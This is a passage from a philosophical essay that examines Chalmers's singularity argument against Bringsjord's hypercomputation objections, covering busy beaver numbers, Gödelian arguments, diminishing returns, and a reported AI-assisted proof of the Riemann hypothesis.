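Chalmers's second reply grants that AI++ might have to be in M3. He points out that computability theory only rules out an AI creating such a machine using its internal resources plus digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains noncomputational processes, an AI that can observe and manipulate them might use them to assemble a super-Turing machine, even though the AI's own outputs are all computable.

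Suppose some mineral flickered in a pattern that encoded the values of h. An AI in M2 could write instructions for digging up the mineral and attaching a sensor to it. Because the instructions are a finite text, some Turing machine can print them. The proof of step 3 does not apply here because the program C would have to simulate the mineral, which no program can do.

The AI would have trouble confirming what it had built. It could check an answer of "stops" by running the program until it stopped, but running a program cannot in general confirm an answer of "runs forever". Any finite record of answers would also fit some ordinary computable device. The AI would therefore have to trust a physical theory about the mineral, as human engineers would. This makes it harder to know that one has built a super-Turing machine, but it doesn't prevent one from building it.

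The more serious doubt is whether anything like the mineral exists in nature. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that no machine, however intelligent, will ever compute a function that Turing machines cannot. The argument is that a machine is a physical device, and that contemporary physics essentially treats hypercomputation as equivalent to breaking physical law. If that is right, M3 contains no machines for Chalmers's second reply to rely on.

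This does not refute Chalmers, because he made his second reply conditional on M3 processes being possible, but it makes that reply much less useful than his first. At best, the second reply shows that the step from M2 to M3 is consistent with computability theory. As with his answer to Penrose, he gives no reason to think that a step requiring unknown physics would happen in time, though he does not need one if AI++ can be in M2.

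### What would make a machine more intelligent than people?

Step 2 deserves a better defence than it gets in Chalmers's summary, and another of Bringsjord's works suggests one. He wrote *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello for *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. A fideist believes something on faith, with little or no evidence. The chapter argues that people who expect the singularity within a century are fideists, and that fideism may be acceptable in religion but not in science. It does not argue that the singularity will not happen.

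To escape the charge, a believer needs either direct perception or a valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. Bringsjord and his co-authors accept that Chalmers's argument is valid but deny that its premises are probable. Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that no machine could turn the mathematical definition of an arbitrary function into a program, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes, but current language models do such introductory exercises easily. They also test a stronger prediction than Chalmers makes, because they consider his "within centuries" too long.

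They have a more principled argument about definitions, which does not depend on the state of AI in 2012:

1. Believers claim to know that machines more intelligent than people will probably arrive.
2. Anyone who knows this must know what the difference in intelligence consists in.
3. Believers do not know what it consists in.
4. So they are not entitled to their claim.

In support of line 3, the three report that they searched the writings of believers for "even an atom of an account of the difference" and found nothing. They want believers to state the difference in terms of which functions people can compute and which functions the machines can. If this is the right way to measure intelligence, step 2 of the main argument looks much more natural, since a machine that computes no new functions would only do the same things faster.

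They expect believers to answer that the machines will play better chess, solve harder logic problems or score higher on intelligence tests. They reply that Chalmers himself considers processing speed insufficient. We already have an algorithm for perfect chess, which is to search every possible continuation, and aliens who could run it on faster hardware would not impress us much. They also deny that computers coordinating every vehicle on the planet in real time would be ultraintelligent, since "their core functionality is rather trivial".

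The complaint has some merit, since Chalmers offers no scale for comparing the intelligence of very different systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++ in a talk. Chalmers's 2010 paper defines them, but only by comparison with people and mice.

But line 2 is too strict. We knew that people are more intelligent than mice long before anyone could describe the difference in terms of computable functions. Chalmers can also use a rough measure. Daniel Dennett objected in the symposium that the human point of view will distort any measure people devise, and Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about. A machine that far exceeded us on that measure would matter a great deal.

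The demand for a difference in functions is also ambiguous. It may refer to the functions a system could compute with unlimited resources and any program, in which case it assumes that intelligence is the same thing as computational class. Or it may refer to the function a system actually computes, which maps the questions it receives to its answers. Believers can easily meet the second demand, because a program that finds proofs and a program that adds numbers compute different functions even though both are in M2.

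Bringsjord later gave a definition that Chalmers could accept. He told Mind Matters (2022) that "real AI" is AI at the human level and above, and he called its operational definition "pretty straightforward": one tries to build something that can match, and maybe exceed, what people do when they use their intellectual skills. This does not fully answer his earlier complaint, because he didn't say how far a machine must exceed people to count as superhuman. But the definition is based on performance and doesn't mention computational class.

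Vernor Vinge, whom Chalmers credits with the term "singularity", answered the chapter in the same collection. He agrees that the software of 2012 would not become superhuman by running very fast, but he calls this the wrong comparison. He thinks the hard part is accepting that a computer could run a mind equivalent to a human one, and that the Turing test is a fairly good criterion for this. If a machine that passed the test were run much faster, the result would be what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". He expects superhuman intelligence to involve a lot more than speed, but the example gives believers a goal as specific as Turing's.

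Vinge's example answers the charge that believers have no account of the difference. It also avoids the objection from the chess example, because the faster system is a general intellect, which can apply the extra time to any problem. Under a deadline, speed even changes which function a system computes, since a fast thinker can correctly answer questions within an hour that a slow one cannot. But the example does not extend to AI++, for which believers have only the comparison with the mouse. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person may still be unable to understand things that no person could understand, and Chalmers treats growth in speed separately from growth in intelligence.

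### Limits on problems and limits on growth

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann also used computability theory to argue against superintelligence in 2012, but he applied the same limit to people and machines. He models minds as systems that interact with their surroundings and evolve without end. In principle, such systems can exceed Turing machines, because as they evolve they may take in outside information that no algorithm could generate. Like Chalmers's second reply, this relies on something outside the program. But Wiedermann's proof shows only that suitable information exists, and he knows of no realistic way to obtain it.

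Bringsjord takes superintelligence to mean the ability to solve problems that human minds cannot solve even in principle, and he concludes that machines will not have it. One of his examples is the busy beaver problem, which asks for the most steps a Turing machine with k internal states can run before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape. For five states the answer is 47,176,870 steps. As k increases, the answer eventually outgrows every computable function, so no computable increase in hardware power can keep up with it.

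Chalmers can accept all this, because AI++ does not have to solve the busy beaver problem for every k. Wiedermann also expects future machines to solve the problems that people can solve in principle, but much faster and more reliably. Those problems include proofs that would take a person a million years to find. A machine that found them in an afternoon would be superhuman by most other definitions, though not superintelligent by Wiedermann's.

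In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling hardware capacity between 1971 and 2014, but only by greatly increasing their spending, since the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.

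Diminishing returns are a more serious objection to Chalmers's argument than Bringsjord's. Chalmers's first reply shows that there may be plenty of room for greater intelligence inside M2, but machines also have to be able to keep improving. His argument assumes that each generation exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount. When Drew McDermott raised the possibility of ever-smaller gains, Chalmers pointed to this assumption and allowed that one can question it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the gains may shrink or take longer than decades to arrive, and progress could stall well short of AI++ without any machine coming near the limits of computability.

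## Has Bringsjord shown that human minds exceed Turing machines?

Bringsjord's secondary argument compares AI with people:

1. Human minds are in M3, so they can compute functions that no Turing machine can.
2. AI can only be in M2.
3. So AI can never reach human level, and Chalmers's first premise is false.

Chalmers answers that there is little reason to accept line 1 and, even if line 1 is true, little reason to accept line 2. Line 3 is also less certain than it looks, since an average person might never use an ability to compute uncomputable functions.

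### Supposing that people are infinite-time machines

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and his two co-authors give a more cautious version. They ask the reader to suppose that people are more powerful than Turing machines (for instance, infinite-time Turing machines), that AI is Turing-level, and that the process of creating AI is Turing-computable. AI would then never reach human level. These suppositions are consistent, so one can deny Chalmers's first premise without contradiction. They conclude that the premise "isn't certain".

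They are right, but this doesn't weaken Chalmers's argument. They count only truths of logic and claims like "I exist" as certain. By that standard, it isn't certain that the sun will rise tomorrow. Chalmers does not claim that kind of certainty. To show that his premise is false, they would have to show that their suppositions are true.

They then go further, claiming that the same reasoning shows none of Chalmers's three premises is beyond reasonable doubt, because we cannot dismiss beyond reasonable doubt the view that human minds exceed Turing machines. This step needs evidence about actual people. They compare the standard to the one for a murder conviction, but a jury does not acquit just because the defendant could consistently be supposed to have an identical twin, without some reason to believe the twin exists. They refer to Bringsjord's earlier work for reasons to believe that human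 minds exceed Turing machines. Even if that work succeeds, Chalmers's premises could still be probable, and the paper's argument that they are not relies instead on the definition of intelligence.

Eden and colleagues printed a response by Michael Anissimov after the chapter. Anissimov cannot tell on what basis the authors place people above Turing machines. He thinks that Occam's razor and decades of cognitive science favour treating the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine, and he attributes the opposite view to "human exceptionalism", the intuition that people have something no machine could duplicate. He misreads the passage slightly, since the authors only suppose that people exceed Turing machines, but his question is fair to ask about the step to reasonable doubt.

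His positive argument is weaker. He combines the Church-Turing thesis with the claim that intelligence is a collection of algorithms, and infers that a Turing machine could be intelligent. Most cognitive scientists may accept the claim about algorithms, but it is the claim Bringsjord denies.

### Bringsjord's own reasons

In his third reply, Chalmers objects that Bringsjord's symposium paper gives no argument for placing people in M3. He notes that Bringsjord has used Gödelian arguments elsewhere, but Chalmers thinks such arguments fail and cites his own 1995 review for the reasons. But that review is about Penrose, whose argument Bringsjord also rejects.

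He explains why in the Mind Matters News interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, posted in December 2022 but apparently recorded about a year earlier. He thinks Penrose reached the right conclusion through poor reasoning. Gödel's theorem applies only to systems with finite proofs and a mechanical test for what counts as an axiom. Bringsjord sides with the logician Ernst Zermelo, who, he says, thought the theorem had nothing to do with the limits of the human mind. If people can reason in ways that are irreducibly infinite, the theorem does not apply to them. Bringsjord therefore needs a separate reason to think that people can reason this way.

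Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen made the case at book length in *Superminds: People Harness Hypercomputation, and More* (2003). Bringsjord's short summary in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* (2009) offers abstract and empirical evidence. The abstract evidence is that mathematicians define and reason about functions that Turing machines cannot compute, using notation that the languages of Turing machines cannot directly represent. The empirical evidence is that no machine had yet refuted Descartes's prediction that machines would never use language as people do or act sensibly in every situation.

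The abstract evidence confuses reasoning about a function with computing it. The proof that no program solves the halting problem is a few lines long, and an ordinary program can check it. Theorems about infinite sets also have finite proofs. The empirical evidence is weaker now that language models converse on almost any subject. Even in 2009, the failure of machines at conversation was equally good evidence that nobody had yet written the right program.

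Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas also give a modal argument, in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004). According to a reviewer's summary, no Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem, but a person possibly could, because we can imagine someone performing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The argument concludes that people exceed Turing machines. The reviewer was rightly unconvinced, because what an imaginary person with infinite speed could do is no evidence of what actual people can do.

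### The busy beaver argument

Bringsjord's most precise argument uses the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The problem concerns Turing machines that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of 0s. The version described earlier is to find S(n), the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before it stops. Bringsjord instead uses Σ(n), the largest number of 1s such a machine can leave on its tape when it stops.

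No program computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could find out whether any n-state machine ever stops by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine that is still running after that will run forever. This would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is also impossible. Σ is uncomputable for similar reasons. But people have worked out both functions for small n:

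| States | Σ(n) | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 | 107 |
| 5 | 4,098 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | unknown | unknown |

Bringsjord and seven colleagues built their argument on a remark of Gödel's, that the human mind has a power "converging to infinity". In *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2006) they describe it as "formidable, not conclusive". Syropoulos's chapter *Hyperminds* sets out the steps:

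1. Suppose that every person is a Turing machine whose complexity is at most some number k.
2. Some people have determined the first few values of Σ.
3. From some n onwards, no Turing machine of complexity at most k can determine Σ(n).
4. If a person can determine Σ(n), that person can determine Σ(n + 1). *(The inductive step.)*
5. By steps 2 and 4, some people can determine Σ(n) for every n.
6. This contradicts steps 1 and 3, so people are not Turing machines of that kind.

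For step 2, the chapter gives the first six values. This is wrong for the standard machines described above, though it may refer to a variant that researchers have studied. It barely affects the argument, because the induction can start from any known value.

Step 3 is true of programs whose only input is n. Suppose a program prints Σ(n) when given n. A large n takes only about log n symbols to write, so we could build the program and the number into a machine with far fewer than n states, and have that machine leave Σ(n) + 1 ones on its tape. No machine of that size can do this, so every program fails once n is large enough. Since only finitely many programs have complexity at most k, all of them fail beyond some n. But people receive other input. A person can learn Σ(5) from a journal, and a very simple machine can report it if someone tells it the answer.

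The argument then depends on step 4. Sceptics object that it implies people will eventually solve every problem. Bringsjord and his colleagues reply that even infinite-time Turing machines cannot solve some problems, and that people cannot solve those either. They claim only that if humanity gets to n, "it can get to n + 1". But step 4 is about a single person, and humanity is a changing group of people who build computers and inherit one another's proofs.

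### Does each value lead to the next?

If a machine stops, we can easily count its steps by running it. Aaronson explains in *Busy Beaver Updates* that the hard part is proving that each of the remaining machines never stops. No systematic method finds all of these proofs.

The history gives the inductive step some support. In 1963 the four-state case looked entirely hopeless to Radó, but Allen Brady published a solution twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state values. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022 proved them in 2024.

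Their method is poor evidence that people hypercompute. The collaborators cut the almost 17 trillion five-state machines down to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones, then wrote programs that sorted nearly all of those that remained into machines that stop and machines that run forever. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that falls into a repeating loop only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. Coq, a program that checks proofs, verified the whole argument. A Turing machine that worked through every possible Coq proof in order would eventually have found the same proof, so the solution requires nothing beyond M2.

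Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, had already counted progress on the five-state case as "a bit more evidence" for Bringsjord. Hertel's software searched the tapes of 1,676,482 undecided machines for patterns and proved by induction that 88% of the machines never stop. If this is evidence of what human minds can do, it is at least as much evidence of what software can do.

Any single value of Σ is computable. A program that prints "4,098" computes Σ(5), and some program just prints Σ(1000), although nobody knows which one. No single program gives the right value for every n. People could therefore determine any finite number of values without hypercomputing. The five known values don't show whether people are Turing machines, because someone who thinks they are also expects them to find the first few. That person disagrees with Bringsjord only about what happens once n is too large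 for a machine as complex as a person.

With six states the problem becomes much harder. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that solving it requires determining whether a machine called Antihydra, discovered in June 2024, ever halts. Antihydra follows a "Collatz-like" rule, meaning one that treats odd and even numbers differently. In a five-state example of Hertel's, a number a becomes 3a/2 + 4 if it is even and 3(a − 1)/2 + 2 if it is odd. The rule is simple, but proving what happens when it is applied forever can be extremely hard.

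Some six-state machines that do stop also run far too long for anyone to simulate step by step. A tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below it, gives a first number. A tower with that many 10s gives a second, and a tower with as many 10s as the second number gives a third. Σ(6) is known to be larger than the third. People may solve the six-state case anyway, but their success with five states does not show that they can.

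A different obstacle at larger sizes is the limit on what can be proved in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard system of axioms for mathematics. Programmers have built a Turing machine with 748 states that searches through the proofs of ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF could prove the value of S(748), it could also prove that this machine never stops, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Blanchard and colleagues mention improved constructions with 636 and 432 states, which were still awaiting verification, and Aaronson's conjecture that ZF cannot settle the value even for 20 states. The logician Harvey Friedman pointed out in a comment on Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that ZF can settle the value for n states only if, for every n-state machine that runs forever, it can prove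 that the machine never stops.

Bringsjord can reply that people are not confined to ZF. In the interview he says that mathematicians will have to invent new axioms to deal with very large infinite sets. They could add the axiom that ZF is consistent, which would settle whether the 748-state machine halts. But the stronger system has its own consistency-checking machine, and so does every system after it. For step 4 to hold at every n, people would have to keep finding stronger axioms and keep knowing that they are true. Lucas and Penrose relied on this ability when they assumed that we can tell whether a formal system is consistent. So Chalmers's 1995 objection also applies to Bringsjord's busy beaver argument, though less directly.

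### If people can hypercompute, why can't AI?

In his fourth reply, Chalmers grants that people are in M3. If people are natural systems, nature contains the noncomputational processes that make them intelligent, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use those processes in an artificial system. He says Bringsjord assumes without argument that our resources for creating AI are limited to M2. This assumption is especially odd here because the theorem that M2 machines cannot program M3 machines does not limit creators who are themselves in M3.

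Bringsjord could say that he means only computers, since he holds that an AI "at the end of the day is a computing machine". Line 2 is then true by definition, but Chalmers's argument allows for other kinds of AI. Like Chalmers's answer to Penrose, the reply has the drawback of depending on unknown physics.

A deeper disagreement is over whether people are natural systems. Bringsjord says in the interview that he is not a materialist. He thinks that numbers and algorithms are real but not physical, and that the minds that grasp them may not be physical either. He cites with approval Gödel's view that the brain is probably a finite digital computer but that a person is more than a brain.

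This avoids the fourth reply, since there may be no physical process to copy. But it makes the emulation argument easier to defend, because if the brain is a digital computer, another computer can emulate it. The emulation will behave as the person does unless a nonphysical mind also steers the brain. Bringsjord would therefore need the strong dualism that Chalmers discussed in 2010. The busy beaver argument, like Lucas's, could not establish that dualism even if every step were sound.

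### Machines that do mathematics

In the interview, Bringsjord challenges anyone who thinks mathematicians' work on infinite sets is algorithmic to produce the algorithm, so that AIs can contribute to mathematics, or at least do so alongside people. He adds that "it's never happened".

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean and has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages.

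The result also bears on the busy beaver problem. Blanchard and colleagues note that the hypothesis had been turned into a Turing machine with 744 states, so the proof settles what that machine does. The inductive step assumes that human minds make this kind of discovery, but a computer program took part in this one.

The Riemann proof counts heavily against the claim that machines cannot do original mathematics. It also undermines Bringsjord's argument that so many past failures to match the human mind should lead us to infer "a fundamental problem" with the attempt. His Lovelace test gives him a stronger defense. It requires a machine to create something genuinely new in a way its designers cannot explain, and he predicted that no machine would pass with work at the frontier of mathematics. The proof seems to meet the first condition, but he would probably deny that it meets the second,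 since he maintains that engineers know what is inside the systems they train.

But no list of proofs can settle whether minds hypercompute, because every such list is finite and some Turing machine could print it, whether people or computers found the proofs. Claude's success doesn't rule out that people have an ability computers lack, and nothing mathematicians have proved so far requires such an ability.

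Bringsjord's conclusions have become stronger than these arguments support. The 2006 paper did not claim to be conclusive, and the 2012 chapter left open whether the singularity would happen. In the interview he calls the singularity "a mathematical impossibility", repeating his main argument that machines at one level cannot create machines at a higher one. He was due to write the "No" side of a debate book with the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport. In his draft of the "Yes" side, *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and that no such argument has been as generally accepted as the halting theorem.
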